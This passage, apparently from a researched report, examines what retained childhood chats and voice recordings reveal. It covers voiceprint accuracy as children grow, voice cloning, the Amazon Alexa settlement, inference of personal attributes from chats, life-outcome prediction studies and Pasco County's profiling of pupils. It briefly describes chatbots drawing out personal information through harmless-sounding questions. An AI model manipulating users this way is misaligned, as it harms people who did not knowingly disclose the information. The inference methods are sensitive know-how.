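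The company is right that an operator that wants to keep its users has some reason to treat them decently, while a data broker that bought only the chats would have no reason to hold them except to exploit them. The Federal Trade Commission relied on much the same distinction in 2000 when it insisted that Toysmart's data could be sold only with the whole business. But it also insisted that the buyer keep the old privacy policy, and 23andMe's buyer accepted a similar duty. Smirks and Pangs had no such duty under the contract it signed in November, so it could have run the platform for six months, closed it, and sold the chats to anybody.

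Some of the terms have changed since then, including the new exclusion of under-18 accounts. The company also says that the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the service. A sentence in a press announcement is weak protection if the buyer later changes its mind, or fails and sells everything again. The judge could approve the sale on the binding conditions that the buyer keep the old privacy policy, honour deletion requests and not resell the chats separately. Smirks and Pangs might then withdraw, but the platform could still find a buyer because a company called Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder.

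Bradbury notes that users can request a copy of their data and delete their accounts now, without waiting for the ruling. Deleting his account is the surest way for Theo to keep his chats from the new owner, but he can do this only if he remembers the account, still has the password, and hears about the sale before the end of the month.

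## Recordings of children's voices

A voice recording contains more information than a typed chat would. Suppose that when Nora was six, she told a talking toy, "I couldn't sleep because I was coughing." The recording contains her voice as well as her words, which might let someone recognise her in another recording. A company can also try to infer her age, her mood or an illness from the sound of her voice, even if she never mentioned them. And a voice-cloning system can use the recording to imitate her saying things she never said.

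A transcript of Nora's words will be just as readable in thirty years. It is much less clear how long the recording could identify her, because her voice will have changed a great deal by the time she is fifteen.

### How software recognises a voice

Software recognises a speaker by making a voiceprint, a set of numbers that should be similar whenever the same person speaks. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. It cuts the audio into slices 25 milliseconds long, starting a new slice every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 80 frequency bands. One second of speech yields about 100 slices, or 8,000 numbers. A neural network then reduces the whole clip to a voiceprint of 192 numbers. The researchers trained the network to tell hundreds of children apart, so it learned to keep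 what distinguishes speakers and ignore much of the rest.

Mathematically, the voiceprint is a vector, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction in a space of 192 dimensions. Systems commonly compare two voiceprints by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two directions agree:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If voiceprints had only two numbers, Nora's stored voiceprint might be (3, 4) and a new recording might give (4, 3). The sum on top would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each arrow would have a length of 5, so the similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A recording of her cousin that gave (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6.

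The system accepts any score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would accept Nora and reject her cousin. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also makes the system more likely to reject Nora when she has a cold. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. This rate is 0 percent for a perfect system and 50 percent for one that guesses at random.

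*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a voiceprint is not as permanent as a fingerprint, although the word suggests it is. The term became popular after 1962, when Lawrence Kersta reported identifying speakers with 99.65 percent accuracy, mainly by looking at printed pictures of their speech. Forensic specialists later rejected the method. Modern systems work much better, but a person's voiceprint still shifts with mood, health, speaking style and the recording equipment. The paper concludes that good results under one set of conditions do not show that a system will work under others. The speaker's age is the most important condition for a childhood recording.

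### Whether a child's voiceprint identifies the adult

Software can recognise children's voices quite well over short periods. *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech* (2016) reports that a system picked one child out of a class of 30 with about 90 percent accuracy in the youngest age group and 99 percent in the oldest. In a simulated school of 288 children, it was right 81 percent of the time. But Purnapatra, Das and colleagues (2020) point out in *Longitudinal study of voice recognition in children* that the descriptions of the data in this line of work do not mention recording each child on more than one occasion.

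Purnapatra and colleagues recorded the same 30 children at school every six months for two and a half years. Shetty and colleagues used yearly recordings of eight children from first to fourth grade. *Identifying Voice Individuality Unaffected by Age-Related Voice Changes during Adolescence* (Suzuki, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2022) used the Japanese dubbing of eight British films made over ten years to test whether software could recognise two voice actors, among six, as they aged from their teens to their early twenties. For comparison with adults, *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of members of the Israeli parliament made up to 15 years apart.

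| Speakers | Time between recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 children, grades 1 to 4 | Same grade | 13% |
| 8 children, grades 1 to 4 | 1 year | 25% |
| 8 children, grades 1 to 4 | 2 years | 32% |
| 8 children, grades 1 to 4 | 3 years | 33% |
| 30 children, aged 4 to 11 at the start | 6 months | 22% |
| 30 children, aged 4 to 11 at the start | 30 months | 42% |
| 2 voice actors | From their teens to 21 or older | 25% to 46% |
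| Adult politicians | Same year | 2.15% |
| Adult politicians | 15 years | 4.58% |

The eight children's figures are averages for a system that the researchers designed to cope with growth. A standard system did worse, with an error rate of 31 percent after one year. Differences in method make it hard to compare the studies directly. The politicians' recordings were ten-second segments made under fairly consistent conditions, while some of the eight children's clips lasted only two seconds. The 30 children's results come from older software and a noisy school. Comparing each group with itself is safer. The error rate for the eight children nearly doubled after one year of growth, while the rate for the politicians took fifteen years to rise in about the same proportion.

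Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a voiceprint made at six or ten identifies the same person at twenty-five. The study of voice actors comes closest, but its results are ambiguous. Its software classified pieces of speech only 50 milliseconds long, so a system that combined several seconds might have done much better. However, it only had to distinguish each actor from four others. Suzuki and colleagues found that the software did better when it was trained on the teenage voice and tested on the adult one than the other way round, and someone using an old childhood recording would also be going from the younger voice to the older.

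Children's voices change as the parts of the body that produce them grow. In boys at puberty, the vocal folds lengthen by about 60 percent and vibrate more slowly, which lowers the pitch. The vocal tract also grows, which changes how the throat and mouth shape the sound. *Genetics and voice production in childhood and adolescence* gives typical pitches at age sixteen as 130 hertz for boys and 220 to 225 hertz for girls. Girls' voices change less, but *Speaking fundamental frequency in pubescent female choristers* reports that they also fall by several semitones. The vocal folds and vocal tract stop growing by about age 21.

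Some differences between children's voices survive puberty. *Seven and up* (Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues, 2016) measured the pitch of ten men whom a British documentary series had filmed every seven years from the age of seven. Their average pitch fell by 105 hertz between seven and fourteen and by another 63 hertz by twenty-one, but boys with relatively low voices at seven tended to become men with relatively low voices. Pitch at seven explained between 37 and 64 percent of the variation in pitch at later adult ages. A boy's pitch could therefore help someone guess how deep his voice will become, but too many men share any given pitch for it to identify him.

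A voiceprint from early childhood is therefore probably a poor way to find an adult. Even the adult error rates would cause trouble in a large search. If a system wrongly accepts 4.58 percent of strangers, searching a million stored voices for one person produces about 45,800 false matches, and at 33 percent it produces 330,000. A searcher who already knows the person's name and home town can narrow the list, but the voice then adds less information.

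A voiceprint made at seventeen is likely to remain usable for much longer than a younger child's, since most of the growth is over. A company can also replace a child's voiceprint every few months as the voice changes. If Nora used the same smart speaker from six to eighteen, its maker could have a voiceprint that still worked when she was thirty, and an account linking it to her earlier recordings. If the company keeps the audio, it can make new voiceprints later with better software, so today's error rates do not limit what someone could do with the recordings in 2040.

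Photographs can identify a child for longer than voice recordings can. In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, Singh (2024) studied 330 children and teenagers and found that software still recognised 98.5 percent of faces after two years and 71 percent after eight, at a setting that wrongly accepted one stranger in a thousand.

### Age, origin and health

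A company may be able to infer some facts about a speaker it cannot identify. Marmor and colleagues estimated the politicians' ages with an average error of 6.3 years. Software with an error that large could not tell an eleven-year-old from a fifteen-year-old, although a system built for children might do better. Their software identified the speaker's gender almost perfectly, but boys and girls sound much more alike before puberty than men and women do.

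The software also identified 75 percent of the Muslim speakers and 78 percent of those born in the former Soviet Union. The researchers think it was probably detecting accents. Overall, it classified religion and birthplace no better than a program that always guessed the largest group, so it would be unreliable for labeling an individual. But an accent can suggest where a child's family comes from without the child mentioning it. A correct guess will still be true when the child is an adult, long after the voiceprint has stopped working.

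Mood is harder to infer reliably, since a six-year-old who sounds frightened may be pretending to hide from a dragon.

Researchers have also tried to detect illnesses such as depression and Parkinson's disease from speech, mostly in adults. Many of these studies compare patients with healthy people, which makes the results look more useful than they would be for the general population. Suppose a system correctly classifies 80 percent of children with an illness and 80 percent of those without it, and that 50 in every 1,000 children have the illness. The system would flag 40 of the 50 ill children but also 190 of the 950 healthy ones, so only about 17 percent of the flagged children would be ill.

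The research on children covers more than speech. *ChildVox*, a test collection for audio models, combines 17 sets of recordings of children from birth to school age and includes tasks such as classifying "physiological sounds". Better detection could help a doctor who examines the child afterwards, but it would be much less useful to an adult when a toy company has kept a probable diagnosis from their childhood.

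### Imitating a voice

Voice cloning requires very little audio. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second sample. In March 2024, OpenAI described a system that used fifteen seconds. A child's single answer to a toy may therefore be long enough to clone the child's voice, and the exposed CloudPets messages included many children's voices. These figures do not measure how often a clone would fool a parent. That depends on the quality of the recording, the length of the call and how worried the parent is. Systems trained mostly on adults may also imitate children less well.

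A clone made from recordings of Nora's voice at six will sound like a six-year-old. A criminal could use it to frighten her grandparents while she is still a child, but it would not fool her bank when she is thirty. Recordings from her late teens would be more dangerous to her as an adult. By then she may have posted plenty of newer recordings, so the old ones would be of little extra use to an impostor. Old recordings matter more for someone who has kept their voice off the internet.

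### Voice data under the law

COPPA has treated an audio file of a child's voice as personal information since 2013. In 2025 it added biometric identifiers that allow automated or semi-automated recognition of a person. Before then, a company that turned a recording into 192 numbers and deleted the audio could have argued that it no longer held the child's voice.

The Federal Trade Commission had also proposed to cover data derived from a child's voice, but it left that wording out of the final rule. The rule clearly covers a voiceprint, but without that wording it is less certain to cover an estimate that a child sounded anxious. The revision also lets a company record a child's simple voice commands without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. In Europe, the GDPR gives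 biometric data extra protection when an organisation uses it to identify someone.

### The Alexa case

The main US case on children's voice recordings concerned Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2018 Amazon began selling a version of its Echo speaker for children. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Each profile contained the child's name, birth date and gender. Amazon saved the child's speech as audio and text and linked the files to the profile.

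By default, Amazon kept these files forever, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years before. In September 2019, two months after the agency first demanded information, the company let users choose automatic deletion after three or eighteen months but left the default unchanged.

Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept a transcript in other databases and continued to use it to improve its products. The transcript and the "play" button both disappeared from the parent's screen, so the parent had no reason to think Amazon had kept the text. Courthouse News describes a video in which a girl told an Echo Dot Kids about her walnut allergy and an adult then tried to delete everything. When the girl asked Alexa what it remembered, it still mentioned the allergy. Amazon said at the time that the device complied with COPPA.

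The complaint also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' recordings for about a year, and that roughly half of them had no business need for it. It further alleged that Amazon repeatedly failed to delete location data from the Alexa app, with some errors lasting into early 2022.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings indefinitely to answer commands, let parents review what their children had said, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a command takes only a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever. It also described children's speech as a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa. After the settlement, Amazon said that parents could easily delete recordings and that it kept them to give parents insight and improve its services.

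A judge approved the settlement on July 19, 2023, and Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company paid a $25 million penalty under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023). That is about $31 per child profile, or about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue at the annual rate given in the complaint.

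The order requires Amazon to find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the children's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks Amazon to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. The order defines a child as someone under 13, so automatic deletion does not seem to cover a profile last used after the child's thirteenth birthday. A girl who talked to her Echo from age five to fourteen and then stopped could leave behind nine years of recordings, unless she or a parent had them deleted.

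Amazon must also delete a child's information when a parent asks, and a user's voice and location data when the user asks. The order counts full transcripts as voice data, so Amazon can no longer delete a recording but keep its transcript. The order exempts records that nobody could reasonably link to a person and voice messages sent to other people.

After a deletion, Amazon may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models and inferences. Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". But the order expressly lets Amazon continue to use data products it had already made, so it could keep models it had trained on recordings that the government said it should have deleted.

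The order also prohibits Amazon from misleading users about how it keeps, deletes or gives access to voice and location data. Amazon had to publish why it collects the data and how to have it deleted, and post a notice of the settlement for six months on its help pages and its dashboard for parents.

Amazon must also run a privacy programme for 20 years, with annual risk assessments, staff training and limits on employees' access. The programme covers only location data, although the complaint had criticised employees' access to voice recordings. To help the government check compliance, a vice president must certify it each year for ten years, and managers must acknowledge the order in writing. Amazon must also report changes in its corporate structure, keep records of complaints and deletion requests, and provide documents and interviews when the government asks. The court retained jurisdiction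 to enforce or change the order.

On March 28, 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo speakers turn speech into text on the device and send the company only the text. Amazon said its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers. Users can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but this disables Voice ID, which recognises who is talking. Families that had chosen local processing now have their audio sent to Amazon and must trust the company to delete it.

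### The case for training on children's voices

If developers never used recordings of children, their systems would serve children badly, because children's speech differs from that of adults. Shetty and colleagues tested two existing speaker-recognition systems on children from kindergarten to tenth grade. The system trained on a large collection of mostly adult recordings had an equal error rate of 16.8 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the one trained on 315 hours of children's speech. The test measured how well software recognises who is speaking rather than what they say, but unfamiliar voices cause trouble for both tasks. Children who can't yet type have the most to lose when a smart speaker doesn't understand them.

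Recordings of six-year-olds also remain useful for training speech recognition long after they are made, because the next generation of six-year-olds will sound much the same. Amazon therefore had a real reason to keep some of them, but a much weaker reason to keep everything that hundreds of thousands of children said at home. Shetty and colleagues trained a system on only 24 hours of scripted speech from 866 children. When they tested it on recordings made in different years, it slightly outperformed the system trained on 315 hours. Commercial speech recognition needs far more material, covering many accents and noisy rooms, but a company could collect it from families who agree to take part, using prompts that don't ask children about their health or their parents.

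## What a childhood record can predict about the adult

Software can use a childhood record to guess at things the child never mentioned, including what sort of adult she will become. Some of these guesses are good, and others are barely better than chance.

A disclosure is something the child said herself, as when Nora, at nine, typed that her mother was back in hospital for chemo. An inference is a conclusion about the child at the time, such as "Nora is under stress at home". A prediction is a forecast about the later adult, such as "Nora will be depressed at twenty-three". Nora's father could confirm the disclosure, and her teacher could check the inference that week. Nobody can check the prediction until she is twenty-three, but someone may act on it long before then.

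Software can easily mix up stated facts and guesses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to read a user's conversations, list personal attributes exhaustively, and give each one a confidence score. A fact the user stated outright gets 0.9 or more, while a guess that is "very speculative but plausible" gets between 0.1 and 0.29. "Mother has cancer" and "prone to anxiety" could therefore both appear in a list about Nora, the first scored 0.95 and the second 0.25. If an engineer later copies the list without the scores, nobody can tell which of the two she said. The instructions also call for stable, general traits, and a nine-year-old may not have many of those yet.

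### What a model can infer from chats

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe their study as the first comprehensive one of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They concluded that models could do this on a scale not previously possible, and that anonymising the text did not prevent it. They also examined the threat of chatbots that ask harmless-sounding questions to draw out personal information.

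*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information, most often about work or education, habits, and mood. The researchers removed messages in which people directly stated things such as their age, gender, religion or family role, then asked a language model to guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

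Llama-3.3-70B got the country right for about 81 percent of people, the gender for 76 percent and the age bracket for 52 percent. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 43, 66 and 40 percent. The model was very good at identifying countries, though Portuguese made most of the Brazilians easy to identify, and it was only moderately better than the baseline on gender and age. Stronger models may well do better.

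The model's mistakes followed stereotypes, as it tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people with fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A fourteen-year-old girl who uses a chatbot to learn programming could easily be profiled as a boy.

The study had no participants under 18, so it doesn't show how accurate such inferences are for children. A child's homework questions probably reveal her age much faster than an adult's questions reveal his. As with voice recordings, a company that keeps the text can run a better model on it later.

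### What an essay at eleven predicts

In 1969, thousands of British eleven-year-olds wrote a short essay at school imagining their lives at twenty-five. They were part of the National Child Development Study, which has followed people born in Britain in one week of March 1958. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used 10,511 of these essays to test how much a language model could infer about the children who wrote them.

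The essays were about 250 words long. Wolfram used an OpenAI model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. He added several hundred simpler measures, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the rate of spelling mistakes. He then trained a group of statistical models to predict results such as reading scores from all these numbers. To test them, he divided the sample into ten parts, trained the models on nine, predicted the results of people in the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

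He measured accuracy with R-squared (R²), which compares a model's errors with those of someone who gives everybody the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose three adults had 10, 12 and 17 years of education. The average is 13, so guessing 13 for everyone gives errors of 3, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 26. A model that predicts 12, 13 and 14 has errors of 2, 1 and 3, with squares that add up to 14. Its R² is 1 − 14/26, or 0.46. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does only as well as guessing the average.

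R² can make a model sound more accurate than it is, because it is based on squared errors. The typical error with the model is √(1 − R²) times the typical error without it. At an R² of 0.26, that is √0.74, or 0.86, so the model reduces the typical error by only 14 percent.

The essays predicted reading ability with an R² of 0.59 at age eleven and 0.58 at sixteen. For teachers' assessments of the same children's schoolwork and behaviour, the figures were 0.57 and 0.56. For scores calculated from the children's genes, they were only 0.14 and 0.15. For the highest level of education reached by age thirty-three, the R² was 0.26 for the essays, 0.29 for the teachers' assessments and 0.19 for the genetic scores. Combining all three gave 0.38.

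Software could get about as much information from one page of writing as from a teacher who knew the child, which is remarkable. But an essay directly shows how well a child writes, and children who write well at eleven usually read well at eleven and at sixteen, so the reading result is closer to a measure of current ability than to a prediction about later life. The education result is more impressive because it covers twenty-two years, but it is much weaker.

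The essays in Wolfram's study were weak predictors of feelings and behaviour, with an R² of 0.08 for scholastic motivation and 0.03 for "internalising" problems, such as withdrawal.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A study begun around 2000 collected much more about each child. It followed thousands of families with newborns in large US cities, deliberately including many unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes and tested vocabulary. By the time the children were nine, the study had recorded 12,942 pieces of information about each family.

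*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers received data on children up to age nine, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for some of the families. They had to predict those outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted predictions. Because every team used the same data and was scored in the same way, a poor result could not be blamed on one researcher's choice of method.

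The results were poor. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best R² was 0.23 for the household's material hardship and 0.19 for the child's school grades. It was 0.06 for the child's "grit", or perseverance, and 0.05 or less for whether the family was evicted, whether the parent was laid off and whether the parent joined a job training programme. The best models were only slightly better than a simple model using four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview about the Challenge that he had been "really, really surprised". The teams tended to fail on the same children, whatever method they used.

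To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been far from the prediction. They divide the error in any such prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Children who look identical in the data will still get different grades at fifteen. The spread around their average grade is the irreducible error, which no algorithm can remove without new information. Learning error is the extra error from estimating that average incorrectly. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. More information about each family would reduce the irreducible error, but the model would then have more to learn from the same number of cases.

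Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last data collection. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.06 out of 4 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but she got 1.50 after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles spent that term doing online school in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered when his mother found out.

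Other events had happened early enough to be recorded, but the survey had missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and Lola did much better than the model predicted. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest available answer, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

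### Why the two results seem to clash

Wolfram presents his findings as evidence against the view, which he associates with the Challenge, that human lives are essentially unpredictable. Comparing the outcomes resolves most of the disagreement.

| Outcome | What the model used | R² | Typical error falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at 16 | Essay at 11 | 0.58 | 35% |
| Education by 33 | Essay, teachers and genes | 0.38 | 21% |
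| Education by 33 | Essay at 11 | 0.26 | 14% |
| Education by 33 | Family background | 0.18 | 9% |
| Household hardship at 15 | Challenge data | 0.23 | 12% |
| School grades at 15 | Challenge data | 0.19 | 10% |
| Motivation at school | Essay at 11 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Grit at 15 | Challenge data | 0.06 | 3% |
| Internalising problems | Essay at 11 | 0.03 | 2% |

The high figures are for a skill the essay itself displays. The essays predicted character and emotional problems about as poorly as the Challenge predicted grit. Wolfram also applied a version of the Challenge's approach to the British children, using facts such as their parents' education and social class. It predicted education with an R² of 0.18, very close to the Challenge's 0.19 for grades. So the real difference is between 0.19 and 0.26, or 0.38 with data from teachers and genes added. That is a worthwhile gain for a social scientist,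 but even the higher figure leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

These comparisons are rough. R² depends on how much the people in a sample differ from one another, and *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* describes the 4,242 children in the contest as coming from disadvantaged families. If the families in a sample are more alike, prediction errors of the same size produce a lower R². Four of the Challenge's six outcomes also concerned the household or the parent, so only two tested predictions about the children themselves.

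*No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it uses the same British essays to predict a different outcome, probable depressive symptoms at age twenty-three, which 497 of 7,226 people reported. Each model's score is how often it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with symptoms than to one without, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best language model scored 0.670 in the main comparison. A simple formula using six facts recorded in childhood, including the child's sex, the father's social class and the teacher's view of the child's behaviour, scored 0.737. Adding the essay to those six facts made no detectable difference.

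The models could extract information from the essays. Two of them could tell a boy's essay from a girl's almost perfectly and did well at identifying children with low ability. They were much worse at identifying children whose teachers saw problems with their behaviour, even in the same year. Kua and colleagues could use only models they ran themselves, because the data licence forbids sending the essays to an outside service. The strongest commercial models might do better, but nobody has tested them on this question.

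Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating a statement about a group as one about a person. Suppose the essay model predicts that a girl will go further in education than five in six of her classmates. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, an R² of 0.26 means she still has about a 28 percent chance of getting less education than average. A thousand girls like her would average well above the class, and a model could estimate their average closely. A university or an advertiser that deals with thousands of people can therefore profit from predictions that are wrong about many of them.

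### Rare outcomes and false alarms

The outcomes people would most want to foresee, such as serious mental illness, are usually uncommon, which makes prediction harder in a way that R² does not show, as the earlier example of detecting illness from children's voices suggested. Suppose 5 percent of people eventually have an outcome, and a test based on childhood chats correctly identifies 70 percent of them but wrongly flags 15 percent of everyone else.

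Of 10,000 people, 500 will have the outcome, and the test flags 350 of them. It also flags 15 percent of the other 9,500, which is 1,425 people. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

350 ÷ (350 + 1,425) = 0.197

or about 20 percent. Four out of five people with a flag on their record will never have the outcome, and the test misses 150 people who will.

The problem is mostly that the outcome is rare. If 30 percent of people had it, the same test would be correct for about two thirds of the people it flagged. For an outcome that affects 5 percent, being correct for half of them would require wrongly flagging less than 4 percent of people without the outcome, down from 15 percent, while still catching as many real cases. Eviction was about this rare in the Challenge, affecting 6 percent of the families used for training, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible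 and portable approach*.

Real results look much like the example. About 7 percent of the people in Kua and colleagues' study had depressive symptoms, compared with 17.5 percent of those their six-fact formula flagged. The formula was also worse at distinguishing people with symptoms from people without them among women than among men.

The flags in the example still carry information. A flagged person has a 20 percent chance of the outcome, compared with 5 percent for people in general and under 2 percent for those the test did not flag. If the flag leads only to an offer of free counselling, that accuracy may be good enough. If someone uses it to turn people away, about four people lose out for each one the test was right about. How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what schools, police forces or employers do with it.

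### Whether years of chats would predict better

A child who uses a chatbot from nine to seventeen may write hundreds of times as much as the British children did in their essays. She will write on good days and bad ones, often about things no survey would cover. Kua and colleagues think that more text from each child, or questions that draw out distress, might recover the performance their models lost. Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) write in *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* that subtle changes in how young people communicate often precede severe mental disorders. A long series of chats, unlike a single essay, could show such a change.

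Chats would also contain some of what the Challenge missed. Lola might have mentioned the neighbour who got her ready for school, and Hennessey could have described the fights instead of ticking a box. If Bella had used a chatbot at thirteen, she might have told it that her father had died. A record that runs to seventeen leaves less time for unexpected events before adulthood than one that stops at nine, but it still can't contain later ones, such as a car accident at twenty or a good boss at twenty-four.

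A smaller set of records can sometimes predict better than a larger one. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams used official registers, with records going back to 1995 and about 4 million people to learn from. Others used a survey whose training data included known outcomes for only 987 people. The best survey model correctly identified 66 percent of those who had a child, and 91 percent of its positive predictions were right. The best register model identified 64 percent, but only 55 percent of its positive predictions were right. The gap was partly because a larger share of the people in the survey had children. But when the researchers compared the two models on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors.

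Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. The registers covered income, housing, schooling and relatives, but not what people wanted. More cases would not have helped much, since the register model had almost stopped improving after 100,000. Sivak and colleagues estimated that a model with all the relevant information, except how luck would affect conception and pregnancy, would still make some mistakes, but far fewer than the real models did.

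A child's chats are more like the survey than the registers in this respect, because children tell chatbots what they want. In Common Sense Media's survey, nearly half of the children who used AI had asked it for advice about their future. But an adult's plan to have a baby within three years is a much better guide to what will happen than a ten-year-old's plan to be a vet. The British essays were entirely about the children's imagined futures, yet they left about three quarters of the variation in education unexplained.

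Chats have weaknesses as evidence. Siblings share accounts, and children paste in homework questions, tell jokes and play characters. Zaman and Garimella found riddles written in the first person, which software could mistake for facts about the writer. They also compared chats with search and viewing histories for 212 of their Indian participants. Chats gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference, while searches on Google or YouTube did better on gender, religion and income. Chat histories appear to be about as revealing as the search histories companies have held for decades, at least for facts of this kind.

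Years of chats would probably predict better than one essay, especially for mental health and for outcomes only a few years away. They are much less likely to make an individual's life at thirty predictable. Chats might add little to predictions based on a few basic facts about the family, as the extra data did in the Challenge, but nobody has measured this.

A convincing study would recruit children whose families agree to donate their chats, and would also gather easily collected alternatives, such as school grades, teachers' ratings and a short survey. The researchers would publish their predictions before the outcomes happened, which Lundberg and colleagues consider some of the strongest evidence available. They would then follow everyone into adulthood and compare a model that had the chats with one that had only the grades, ratings and survey. The sample would have to be large, because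 if an outcome affects 5 percent of people, it takes 10,000 participants to get 500 cases. Kua and colleagues had only 99 in their test group. The study would also be slow, since a child who is ten now will turn twenty-five in 2041.

Researchers could get an earlier, rougher answer from people who are already adults. Someone who began using ChatGPT when it came out, at fourteen, is about eighteen now and may still have all their chats. Several thousand such volunteers could donate their chats this year, and researchers could check on their education, work and health at twenty-three. The sample would leave out people who had deleted their chats, who may well be those with the most to hide. A company that keeps a user's chats from age fourteen to thirty would not need volunteers, because the later chats would record much of what happened to the user as an adult.

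## How childhood profiles are used in decisions about adults

A childhood record or profile usually affects an adult because somebody acts on it. The record may be true but no longer relevant. Theo told a chatbot at fifteen that he was making himself sick after meals, and a life insurer that learned this when he was thirty might charge him more even if he had been well since sixteen. The profile may also be wrong. If software labelled Nora "falling behind in mathematics" while her mother was in hospital, the label could outlast the problem, and Nora couldn't dispute it because she had never seen it. Character.AI's internal risk scores about people could persist in the same way.

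Exposure can hurt people even when nobody is deciding anything about them. In October 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. An extortionist could use what Theo told his "therapist" character in the same way, and it might be worth more when Theo is forty and has a career to protect. Identity thieves have little use for what a child said, because they mostly need the child's name, birthdate and official numbers.

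People may also censor themselves because they expect someone to keep a record. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among children who use chatbots. A teenager who doesn't ask about an eating disorder for this reason could miss out on help, even if no one ever opens her record.

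The best-documented cases of officials acting on childhood profiles come from schools and the police, and most involve people who were still children at the time.

### The Pasco County sheriff's lists

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a secret list of 420 pupils who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". Bedi and McGrory (2020), in *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, describe how the office made it. Analysts combined the school district's data on grades, attendance and behaviour with the state's child-welfare records and the office's own files, which covered runaways, custody disputes and who was friends with whom. They rated each child from "on track" to "critical" in 16 categories. Getting one D on a report card or having been abused was enough for an "at risk" label in a category.

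The office did not tell the children or their parents. It said it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes. It also said the list identified children at risk of self-harm or becoming victims. In its manual, however, the office mentioned neither risk and encouraged officers in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, called the association between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said the vast majority of children flagged this way would never get into serious trouble.

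In May 2021, during a federal investigation into the data sharing, the district and the sheriff agreed that officers stationed in schools would lose access to pupils' data. The Associated Press (2021) reported that a sheriff's analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access, and that the sheriff's office could still get the data in emergencies. Sheriff Chris Nocco denied that his officers had ever relied on grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal.

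The lawsuit against the sheriff concerned a separate list of "prolific offenders", which the office compiled from criminal histories and social networks. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020) found that this programme had covered almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them minors. Deputies came to their homes repeatedly and wrote citations for things like long grass and missing house numbers. In one video, a deputy told a woman they were citing her because her son was on the list.

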